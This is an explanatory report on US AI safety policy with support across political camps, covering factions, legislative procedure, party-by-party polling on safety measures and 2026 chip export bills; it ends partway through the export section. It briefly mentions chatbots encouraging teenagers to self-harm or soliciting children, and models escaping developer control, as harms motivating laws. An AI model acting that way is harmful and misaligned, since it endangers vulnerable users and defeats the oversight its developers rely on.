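# AI Safety Policies with Support Across Opposing Political Camps, and the Reasons for It

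## What counts as an AI safety policy, and what counts as support across camps?

AI safety policy means laws, regulations and other public measures meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems. The harm may affect one person, as when a chatbot encourages a teenager to self-harm, or many people, as when a model helps an attacker disable a power grid or escapes its developer's control. In the United States, the subject cuts across party lines. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. The vote followed a campaign that united left-wing Democrats and union leaders with religious conservatives and far-right populists, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Other proposals have drawn support from only one party, or have attracted famous signatories but advanced no further.

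Safety measures are only part of what newspapers call AI legislation. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to a count cited in *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026). Curl and Rozenshtein sort the harms at issue into six kinds: misinformation, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, economic harm from automation, security threats and psychological harm. Most of the measures below deal with the last two. Rules on copyright, layoffs or the electricity bills of data centres mostly fall outside safety policy, but these issues matter to its politics because they are often what first made voters or senators angry at AI companies.

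Two people can both call for AI safety and have different laws in mind, because political groups use the word "safety" differently. *The AI Factions*, Gage's guide to the groups active in AI politics, lists four uses. AI safety advocates mean the risk of human extinction, AI ethics advocates mean bias and discrimination, and Trump's populist supporters mean the safety of children. The pro-technology right sees it as a cover for rules that protect big companies from competition.

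### The main measures

Curl and Rozenshtein also sort policies by whom they target, along a chain from chip manufacturers through model developers to end users. Most of the measures that have drawn political attention target chip manufacturers or model developers. Several apply only to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

- Chip export controls ban or license the sale of advanced AI chips to rival countries, above all China.
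- Preemption means a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject. The moratorium, the version that the Senate rejected in 2025, would have stopped states from making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years. Here the safety measure is to leave the states their authority.
- Incident reporting obliges developers to tell a public authority about critical safety incidents, such as the theft of a model or loss of control over it.
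- Safety disclosure obliges developers to publish how they look for dangers in their models and what they do about them.
- Third-party audits bring in an outside body to check whether a developer follows the law or its own safety commitments.
- Compute thresholds settle who must obey a rule: it applies only above a set amount of training computation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).
- Whistleblower protection stops companies from punishing employees who report dangers.
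- Child protection rules limit what chatbots may do with minors, or keep minors away from them.
- Testing and blocking powers let government examine a model and, in the stronger versions, hold back its release or order a shutdown. The body that tests models now is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
- Calls to halt superintelligence ask governments to forbid, at least for a time, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

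### The camps and what they want

A camp is a group with a shared political outlook, and each party contains several. People belong to more than one, and change.

The pro-technology right wants AI built as fast as possible. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* names the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, President Trump's former "AI czar", as typical members. They expect cures for diseases and very fast growth, and they believe the United States is in a race with China and could lose its lead if it accepts any restraint. So they favour preemption, heavy investment and few rules. The article describes them as the smallest group on the right, but says their money and allies in high office give them influence far beyond their numbers.

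The populist right opposes it, distrusting large technology companies and asking who will pay for their plans. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri makes this case in *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It* (2026). He wants to legally require data-centre owners to supply their own power and protect household electricity rates, and he wants criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots solicit children sexually or coach them toward self-harm. He sees these fights as a matter of self-government, of whether citizens or engineers in Palo Alto set the rules. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has called the administration's attempts to override state AI laws "bad policy", according to the Institute for Family Studies' *A GOP revolt over AI is taking shape* (2026).

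Social conservatives often reach the same votes for different reasons, rooted in family and religious belief. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, told Woolf that she wants light regulation in general but firm guardrails for children. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, traced much of the unease on the right to the belief that God made humans in his image and that nothing should supersede them. In The Daily Signal's *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, Tim Estes, founder of a company that makes the internet safer for children, says this pro-family side has allied with populists and with conservatives worried about Chinese influence, united by opposition to the people who want to accelerate AI.

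Libertarians worry more about government discretion than about the technology. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, written for the Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) argues that official vetting of new models invites politicians to punish companies they dislike and lets large firms capture the regulator. But he thinks the White House's informal, nominally voluntary reviews are in some ways worse than a formal licensing agency, since nobody can see the standard or appeal against it. He wants Congress to pass a narrow law with clear limits.

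National-security hawks want to keep advanced chips out of Chinese hands, though many of them are friendly to the industry on domestic rules. The American Conservative gives the American Enterprise Institute and the Hudson Institute as examples, and contrasts them with Sacks and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who favour selling to Chinese customers. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* does not treat the hawks as a camp, because nearly everyone in Washington invokes "beat China" to support contradictory policies. That is a fair warning about the slogan, but the hawks have a definite demand on chips, and it has mattered enough in Congress that this report follows them separately.

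On the left, labour progressives start with concerns about work and power. In a letter to Congress in Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), signers including the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, ask for protection against workplace surveillance and discrimination, and for a federal law that sets minimum standards while letting states go further. But unions don't all agree with each other. Gage notes that the building trades want the construction jobs that data centres bring and resist proposals to halt that construction.

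Civil-rights and AI ethics advocates care most about harm that automated systems already do, especially to minorities. Justen dates this camp to the mid-2010s, when researchers documented racial bias in facial recognition and in tools that judges use for sentencing. The camp wants laws like Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Many of these advocates resent the attention that speculative catastrophes receive.

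AI safety advocates are the people most worried about those catastrophes. Their movement grew out of online forums and the effective altruism network, and widened after 2023, when eminent computer scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton joined the warnings. In the post-election edition of the guide, Gage (2026) sums up the belief of its best-funded wing: advanced AI could be catastrophic, frontier developers need binding rules now, and both parties have to own the issue. A more radical wing wants to shut development down. The two quarrel over Anthropic, a developer that some regard as the careful company in the race and others as a hypocrite. (Justen, a source for much of this history, discloses that his employer takes money from one of the movement's main funders.)

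Observers sometimes disagree about which camp a group belongs to. The American Conservative calls the Alliance for a Better Future socially conservative and quotes its adviser Brad Littlejohn, who compares unconstrained AI to a runaway train. Gage lists the same group as a pro-AI ally of the technology right. A group's name or self-description is therefore weak evidence of cross-camp support (support from camps that normally oppose each other), and the measures it backs are better evidence.

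### The lines inside each party

Most elected Republicans do not belong firmly to any of the right's camps. The American Conservative describes a large middle group that is pro-business, not very informed about AI and not very committed. This group usually sides with the technology right but will make small concessions to the populists. If that is right, a few determined senators can matter more for how they sway this group than for their own votes.

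Democrats are also divided. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) described a party torn between a populist message against technology billionaires and data centres and an approach friendlier to innovation. Eleven advocacy groups complained that the leaders of a new House Democratic commission on AI had deep ties to the industry. Ted Lieu, a co-chair, said the commission's aim was a federal standard. According to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026), New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause on data centres, and Kristen Gonzalez, a progressive state senator who had earlier advocated a three-year pause, campaigned to extend it.

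The same divisions also make unusual alliances possible. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, told Axios he was looking for common ground with libertarian Republicans on surveillance, an issue on which the two factions have long agreed.

### Five steps of support

"Bipartisan" can describe anything from two names on a press release to a statute. Five steps need separating:

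1. Signatures. People or organisations from opposing camps sign the same letter or statement.
2. Sponsors from both parties. At least one Republican and one Democrat put their names to a bill.
3. A committee vote. Committee members from both parties vote to send the bill on to the full chamber.
4. A cross-party floor vote. In a recorded vote of a full chamber, most voting members of each major party are in favour.
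5. A law in force. The measure has passed, and the people it covers now have to obey it.

Signing an open letter is easy and binds nobody. A letter can also bring together different camps without having support from both parties. Unions, civil-rights organisations and AI safety groups such as the Future of Life Institute signed the Economic Policy Institute's letter, but no conservative organisation did. Sponsorship by one legislator from each party shows only that those two agree. Committees are small, and a bill that one approves unanimously may still not advance. Hawley's bill on chatbots and children passed the Senate Judiciary Committee 22–0 in April 2026, but in June he was complaining of pressure to keep it from a floor vote.

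A law can still be delayed or blocked after it passes. Colorado enacted its AI Act in May 2024, then delayed the main provisions until at least June 2026, and federal courts have blocked election deepfake laws in California and Hawaii, as Curl and Rozenshtein report. A law in force also doesn't imply that the earlier steps took place. Where one party dominates a legislature, as Democrats do in California, it can pass a safety law without the other party's help. The scale records how far a measure got, so the breadth of its support needs a separate check at each step.

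Executive orders do not count as evidence of support across camps, since a president can issue one alone. The White House's national framework for AI, which urges Congress to preempt state laws, does not count either. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* calls the White House framework "a non-binding list of recommendations".

### How a bill moves, or fails to

A bill introduced in Congress goes to the committee that handles its subject. The committee's chair, who comes from the majority party, decides whether to hold hearings and a vote. Most bills die in committee without anyone voting against them, so a stalled bill is poor evidence of opposition.

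The Congressional Research Service's *Suspension of the Rules in the House* (2025) describes suspension of the rules, the House's fast procedure for uncontroversial bills. The Speaker chooses which bills may use it. Debate lasts at most 40 minutes, members cannot offer amendments on the floor, and a single vote both suspends the rules and passes the bill. Passage takes two-thirds of the members present and voting. The bill does not need committee approval first. If the vote falls short, the House can take the bill up again under ordinary procedure, where a simple majority is enough.

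In the Senate, a minority can block most bills by refusing to end debate. This is called a filibuster, and overcoming it takes 60 of 100 votes. The main way around it is budget reconciliation, a process for tax and spending bills that limits debate so a bare majority can pass them. However, senators can challenge provisions in these bills that have no real effect on the budget.

AI provisions can also pass as part of the annual National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), to which members of Congress attach measures that might never get a vote alone. A member may vote for the final package while opposing some of its provisions, so the vote is weak evidence of whether that member supports its AI provisions.

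A state governor can veto a bill that both chambers have passed, and overriding the veto usually takes a supermajority. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill with a "kill switch" requirement in 2024. In 2026 he signed bills on independent verification and AI auditors that had no such requirement (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*).

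### The change of control in January 2027

Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress through 2025 and 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, with at least 54 Senate seats and, by an Associated Press estimate, about 255 of the 435 House seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). When they take control in January 2027, they will chair the committees and decide which bills reach the floor.

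With 54 Senate seats, Democrats will still need six Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. President Trump can also veto what passes, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. The House fast track, which requires a two-thirds vote, becomes easier for Democrats. If every member votes, two-thirds is 290, so a united Democratic party would need only about 35 of some 180 Republicans. A bill could pass that way with four in five Republicans against it, which is well short of a cross-party vote.

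Democrats also disagree about what to do with the majority. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who caucuses with them, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. According to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), Representative George Whitesides of California rejects the choice between doing nothing and banning AI, and is founding a House caucus on AI safety with Don Beyer, a fellow Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

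## Do Republican and Democratic voters want the same AI rules?

Majorities of Republican and Democratic voters agree on most of the AI safety measures that pollsters have asked about. Both want testing before release, binding standards and a way to shut down dangerous systems. They differ more on the goals of AI policy, particularly competition with China and environmental protection. Democrats are also now more worried about AI than Republicans, which was not the case a few years ago.

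### How worried each party is

The Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, questioned 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. They used a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling, which makes the poll more reliable than the many that rely on volunteers. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults chose "too fast" and 8% chose "too slow". The "too fast" share was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans. With ordinary sampling error, the true Republican share could easily be half.

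In the same poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government's approach to AI to keep the technology under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Republicans and Democrats agreed on both. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), Republicans gave more weight to economic growth and to competing with countries like China, while Democrats gave more to limiting environmental harm.

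Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,202 adults on almost the same days and asked about more drastic dangers. Of those adults, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails. When asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86% were in favour and 9% were opposed. These figures are for all adults, but so few opposed the standards that they would be a minority of Republicans even if all of them were Republicans.

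The partisan gap in concern about AI has changed direction since 2023. From 2021, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats, as Pew Research reported in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults and found Democrats more pessimistic, with 45% of them expecting AI to affect the country negatively over the next decade, compared with 38% of Republicans.

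The size of the new gap varies by pollster. In a YouGov poll from 29 May to 1 June 2026, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said "too quickly", a gap of five points. Four months later, AP and NORC found a gap of 22 points. Republicans may have become less worried over the summer as President Trump argued against slowing down. But the two pollsters draw their samples and word their questions differently, so comparing their results can't show whether that happened.

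By February 2026, Democrats had also become more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, according to Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*. This is probably because a Republican now runs the government. But majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans all told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little to regulate AI, so this distrust doesn't amount to opposition to rules.

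### Support for specific measures

General worry about AI is a poor guide to which laws voters support. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, has the fullest breakdown by party of support for particular laws. The institute, a Washington policy group sympathetic to regulation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters through volunteer online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026. A second source, *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, includes a national survey of 2,509 adults from February 2026. The program briefs respondents on a proposal and shows them arguments before asking for a decision.

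| Measure | Democrats in favour | Republicans in favour | Pollster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 88% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 84% | 83% | AI Policy Institute |
| Mandatory standards, rather than no regulation | 82% | 77% | AI Policy Institute |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | AI Policy Institute |
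| Whistleblower protections for AI company employees | 68% | 70% | AI Policy Institute |
| Export controls on AI to adversaries | 61% | 72% | AI Policy Institute |
| National-security testing by government | 56% | 65% | AI Policy Institute |
| Coordination with allies on standards | 55% | 49% | AI Policy Institute |
| Barring states from regulating AI | 16% | 20% | AI Policy Institute |
| A new federal agency for AI | 85% | 79% | Program for Public Consultation |
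| Government tests for AI that makes critical decisions | 82% | 78% | Program for Public Consultation |
| Government audits of such AI already in use | 77% | 73% | Program for Public Consultation |
| An international treaty on large-scale AI | 82% | 78% | Program for Public Consultation |

Most of these gaps could easily be due to chance. The AI Policy Institute surveyed only about 339 Republicans, and its stated margin of error implies that two party groups of that size must differ by roughly ten points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Only the 11-point gap on export controls exceeds that threshold, and barely. A Miami Herald article, *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?*, reports another of the institute's results, in which 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans backed a formal government review before release. In the June survey, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans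 backed a similar measure. Either result alone would give the wrong idea of how partisan the measure is.

Still, Republicans are more supportive than Democrats of measures about foreign adversaries or national security, and less supportive of those that put government in charge of standards or involve other countries. This pattern fits the priorities in the AP-NORC poll. It also fits the camps within each party, since a Republican voter can support export controls and safety tests without taking a view on the more speculative risks.

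The Maryland proposals on testing and audits cover AI that decides on loans, insurance claims or jobs, and are partly meant to prevent unintended bias. They are close to what civil-rights advocates want and to what Colorado legislated. Republican politicians have rarely led on this issue, yet 78% of Republican respondents supported the tests. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports higher Republican support in the programme's 2025 survey, at 84%, compared with 81% of Democrats.

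The partisan gap on international cooperation can depend on how the question is asked. Overwhelming majorities of the Maryland respondents in both parties said the United States should work with other nations on a treaty. But when Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters in May 2026 to choose between coordinating with other countries and acting independently, six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence. People who support a treaty when asked about it alone may still prefer that the country act independently, and a senator voting on a real treaty would hear both preferences from voters.

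Only 16% of the AI Policy Institute's respondents would have barred states from regulating AI, making preemption the least popular proposal in its survey. The most common answer in both parties, chosen by 50% overall, was that states should regulate until Congress passes federal legislation. Another 20% wanted states to set their own rules indefinitely. So most voters rejected a moratorium that would leave AI with neither state nor federal rules, but many of them could probably accept federal rules that later replaced the state ones.

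The institute's side-by-side list of party results covers fifteen measures, but not incident reporting. Respondents would probably favour it too, since they favoured so many related measures, but this is a guess.

### Slowing down, pausing and banning

Support for stopping AI development depends more on how the question is asked than support for any other measure does. When Quinnipiac offered four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which covers a poll from the same month, also reports that the public wants to slow AI but not stop it.

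The AI Policy Institute asked about a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, which would last until research proves them safe. Support depended on the alternative offered. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. When the institute simply asked whether companies should hold off on smarter-than-human AI until they can show that they control it, 82% agreed, and Republicans and Democrats differed by one point.

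An advocate of a ban can therefore cite 82% or 63%, and an opponent can cite 21%, all from the same respondents over the same two days. The 21% is probably the best guide for a legislature that is also considering standards. The 82% reflects a widespread feeling that nobody should build what they can't control, but respondents gave up nothing by agreeing, and the statement doesn't specify who would decide that a company had demonstrated control.

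### An experiment in seven countries

If people's views on AI rules depended on whether they were on the left or the right, that pattern would likely appear outside the United States too. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with a survey of 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Dynata ran the survey in December 2025, with at least 2,000 people in each country and quotas for age, gender and education.

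The study used a conjoint experiment, in which researchers show people pairs of invented proposals and infer from their choices which features matter. The proposals varied in three features: their purpose ("people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI"), who would develop the rules (government authorities or technology firms), and the level at which the rules would apply (national or international). A computer combined these values at random. After reading a short account of the benefits and risks, each respondent saw nine pairs, three each on AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. For every pair, they picked the proposal they preferred and rated both from 1 to 7.

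Because the combinations were random, the other features average out in a comparison of proposals that aimed at safety with those that aimed at innovation. Respondents chose the safety proposals about 56% of the time and the innovation proposals about 44% of the time, a difference of 12 percentage points. This difference was roughly four times as large as the preference for government over firms or for international over national rules.

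The twelve-point difference looks small partly because both proposals had the same purpose in about 43% of the pairs, so respondents had no choice to make between safety and innovation. Allowing for that, they chose the safety proposal about 60% of the time when the purposes differed. This is a clear preference, but much weaker than the one found by direct questions such as Quinnipiac's, where 81% of Americans said that safety should come before innovation.

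The preference for safety appeared in all three domains. It was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and statistically indistinguishable from zero in China. Americans also preferred government authorities to technology firms but had no clear preference between national and international rules.

Political ideology made no significant difference to whether people thought AI needs regulation or which kind they chose. Left-leaning respondents did not favour government authority more strongly, although Lundgren and Tallberg had expected them to. People put more weight on safety if they thought AI was risky, thought its consequences were unpredictable, or expected it to affect them personally for the worse.

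This is good evidence that wanting AI rules isn't inherently left-wing, but weaker evidence about Republicans and Democrats. Lundgren and Tallberg measured ideology with three questions, on income equality, public ownership and government responsibility, rather than asking about party. An American could hold left-wing views on income and still follow Trump on AI. They also pooled respondents from seven countries, 2,012 of whom were from the United States.

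An older German study points the other way. Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025), in *Understanding support for AI regulation*, analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people from June 2023. Using a Bayesian network, which models how answers depend on one another, they found that support for legal requirements depended strongly on political alignment and on whether people thought existing policy adequate. They measured alignment by which party people intended to vote for, which is closer to party identity than the three economic questions are. This may explain part of the disagreement, since support may depend on party loyalty but not much on economic ideology.

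### What happens when questions name a cost

Many pollsters ask whether people want something good without mentioning its drawbacks. In September 2025, Demand Progress, an advocacy group on the left, asked 2,000 adults whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. The preceding question in its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) was whether AI could be dangerous, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons". Few people will defend releasing unproven systems right after answering that question.

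Polls not run by advocates also find high support. A Quinnipiac University poll found 86% support for independent standards, with a question that mentioned slower development. The Maryland researchers go further and show respondents the strongest arguments against each proposal, which experts from both sides have reviewed. Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that majorities found four of the five arguments against testing AI before use convincing, and that Republicans found them more convincing than Democrats did. Most Republicans in these surveys still supported the tests. But support for one proposal in the 2025 survey fell from 81% to 74% in a year, with support still level between the parties, according to the Program for Public Consultation.

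Money has a larger effect. In a Politico poll that RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes, 37% would support a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it added $50. The poll was about infrastructure, where the cost counts against the industry. There is no comparable figure for how cost affects support for safety rules, but voters might also reconsider a testing law if they learned it would delay a medicine or raise the price of a subscription.

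The alternative a poll offers matters nearly as much. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% favoured banning local data centres when the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but 38% favoured the identically worded ban when the alternative was data centres with guardrails.

The industry's most common argument against rules, that they would let China win, does badly in polls. Fox News reported in December 2025 that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. In a July 2024 AI Policy Institute poll, cited by Public Citizen (2026), 75% of each party preferred a "careful, controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible. But the word "careful" makes that option sound more appealing. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety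 Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that it is unclear how people would rank this against safety. Republicans care more about the competition, so they are the voters most likely to change their position if they come to see safety and staying ahead of China as conflicting goals.

All these comparisons change the price, the rival option or the reason for speed. They can't show how much an argument about children would add to one about catastrophe, or what would happen if Trump endorsed or attacked a measure. His position could matter a great deal, because voters who know little about a subject often follow their party, and many people know little about AI. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* asked 5,154 adults in July 2026 which of twelve statements about AI were accurate. The average score was 48%, about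 the same as random guessing.

### Broad agreement and few laws

The Maryland researchers based their domestic proposals on bills in Congress, and majorities of both parties supported them nationally and in all 39 competitive states and districts surveyed. Steven Kull, who directs the programme, concludes that the public has far more common ground than Congress does. He has a point, but the programme chose its questions because earlier surveys had found bipartisan support for them, so its results can't show how often Republican and Democratic voters agree.

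Americans agree less on who should regulate AI than on whether it should be regulated. Gallup found that 97% think AI safety should be subject to rules, but only 54% think the government should create them, and 53% think companies should create them together. In the December Fox News poll, voters split almost evenly over whether the technology industry, state governments or Congress should oversee AI. Independent testing has broader support, with 72% in Gallup's survey wanting experts from outside the company to run safety tests.

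Salience, or how much an issue weighs when people vote, is probably the bigger problem. In *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection*, Harbath reports that 81% of voters call it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. But people can call many issues important if they don't have to rank them. Voters' complaints in the 2026 campaign were more local. Opposition to a data centre in one's own community rose from 65% in March to 72% in September, according to Quinnipiac, and candidates from both parties ran against AI expansion. That anger may help a safety bill, or it may lead only to disputes over zoning and electricity rates.

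Neither party has a strong reputation on AI. In an NBC News poll from early 2026, reprinted by The Greek Courier (2026), 20% of voters thought Republicans handled the issue better and 19% chose Democrats, the lowest shares for any issue in the poll. In September, an AP-NORC poll found that 39% trusted neither party. The Republican pollster Bill McInturff called the issue "up for grabs". Either party could gain support on AI, but neither faces an obvious political penalty for leaving a popular bill in committee.

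Legislators may also weigh AI safety against innovation differently than their constituents do. In the seven-country experiment, respondents with high incomes, high levels of education and professional or managerial jobs favored safety over innovation less strongly than others did. Most members of Congress fit that description, and they hear from the industry far more often than a typical voter does.

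At the end of September 2026, Trump announced an agreement under which AI companies would police their own safety, with voluntary outside assessments instead of new federal rules. The agreement conflicted with public opinion in June, when the AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%.

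## Why do limits on chip exports win support from both parties?

Republicans and Democrats both support limits on chip exports because almost nobody in either party wants China's military to use American AI chips. Members of Congress can agree on that while disagreeing about how to regulate AI at home. Democrats also have a partisan reason to vote for tighter limits, because the Trump administration has loosened them. Voting against Trump's policy is harder for some Republicans.

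In January 2026 the House voted 369 to 22 to pass a bill on cloud access to chips. In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add three more chip bills to the annual defence bill. As of 5 December 2026, none of these measures is law.

### How the measures work

Developers train frontier models on thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs the most sought-after ones. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require companies to get a licence before selling such chips abroad, and can refuse it. The Trump administration has used this power selectively, and in May 2026 it licensed sales to China of the H200, an older Nvidia processor, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). A president can relax the rules this way without asking Congress, and several of the bills would limit that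 freedom.

The licensing rules cover the physical export of a chip but not its use over the internet. A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent time on one in a Malaysian data centre. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the licensing system to such rentals. The bill, as printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item through a network from another location. The definition covers only uses that the Commerce Secretary determines could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, so the bill's effect would depend on the administration in office.

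The Chip Security Act deals with smuggling. Nvidia sells many of its chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into systems for data centres and cloud companies, so it may not know where a chip ends up. The bill would require a means of checking the location of advanced chips, and exporters would have to report any that someone had diverted or tampered with. (Insiders can expose diversion too, which is one argument for protecting people who report export violations.)

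The AI OVERWATCH Act would temporarily ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other "countries of concern". It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other sales of advanced chips. The version that leaders have agreed to put in the defence bill has its own language on remote access, which Senator Dave McCormick of Pennsylvania supports.

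The MATCH Act applies to the machines that make chips. The most important suppliers include the Dutch company ASML and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron, so controls on American exporters alone are not enough. The bill would give allied countries 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they didn't, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' equipment.

The GAIN AI Act, an earlier proposal from 2025, would have required chipmakers to serve American buyers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern. It was milder than a ban because it only set the order of sales.

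### Who voted for them

| Bill | Vote | Result | Party split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | House Foreign Affairs Committee | 51–0 | No member opposed it |
| Remote Access Security Act | Full House, 12 January 2026 | 369–22 | Democrats 202–0, Republicans 167–22 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | House Foreign Affairs Committee, 21 January 2026 | 42–2, one "present" | Both noes and the "present" vote were Republican |
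| Chip Security Act | House Foreign Affairs Committee, March 2026 | 42–0 | No member opposed it |

The House vote on remote access is the only one of these that meets the definition of a cross-party floor vote. The roll call in the Congressional Record (2026) lists names without parties, but matching each name to a party shows that every Democrat and 88% of the Republicans who voted were in favour. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Jim Jordan, who agree on very little, both voted yes.

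Nobody spoke against the bill in the debate, so the 22 Republicans who opposed it gave no reasons there. They included Thomas Massie and Chip Roy, both persistent critics of federal power. Twenty of the 22 also voted against a bill on trade with Africa a few minutes later. They probably oppose many bills that House leaders bring up under the fast procedure, and may have had no special objection to chip controls.

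AI OVERWATCH divided the right much more than its 42–2 committee vote suggests. According to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*, Trump's supporters saw the bill as undermining his authority, and both David Sacks, then at the White House, and the activist Laura Loomer opposed it. Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, replied that the bill carried out Trump's own plan and that foreign governments and corporate lobbyists were behind a campaign of "lies and half-truths". Rich McCormick of Georgia and Andy Barr of Kentucky voted no, and Darrell Issa of California voted present.

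The Chip Security Act was easier for Trump's allies to accept. It would help enforce existing limits, whereas AI OVERWATCH would let Congress overrule the president on what those limits should be. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the Chip Security Act in the House, and Tom Cotton of Arkansas leads it in the Senate. *UNANIMOUS*, the announcement of the vote from Huizenga's office, emphasised that the bill supported the administration's AI Action Plan and had benefited from its technical advice.

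The MATCH Act's Senate sponsors are two Republicans, Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch, and two Democrats, Chuck Schumer and Andy Kim. This bipartisan sponsorship puts the bill at the second of the five steps of support, while the other bills have each won at least a committee vote.

Republican voters were more likely than Democratic voters to support export controls in the AI Policy Institute's June survey, but all of the opposition in these House votes came from Republicans. This could be because Republican members like the policy but don't want to vote against a Republican president.

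### Why GAIN failed and the 2026 bills got further

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to get the GAIN AI Act into the defence bill in 2025. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia lobbied against the act with support from the White House, and Congress dropped it from the final package. Banks later said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act.

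Banks was more successful in July 2026, when he got AI OVERWATCH into the Senate's version of the next defence bill, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. The Chip Security and MATCH Acts were part of the same effort, and by mid-July the Chinese government was already denouncing all three additions, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). By September, Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, had agreed to include Cotton's bill in a manager's amendment, a large package of changes that leaders negotiate in advance.

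The industry fought these bills too. The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, led a letter on 3 September urging congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two chipmakers also lobbied the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. Anthropic was the main exception among the large AI companies. Besides its stated concern for safety, it has a commercial reason to favour the controls, because it competes with Chinese developers.

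Nvidia then became a much less effective opponent of the limits because of an inquiry into its customers. In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce departments were investigating whether buyers of Nvidia chips had illegally sent them on to China. Much of the attention was on Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that Commerce also restricted seven Asian firms, and that documents showed the administration had approved huge chip sales to Chinese companies.

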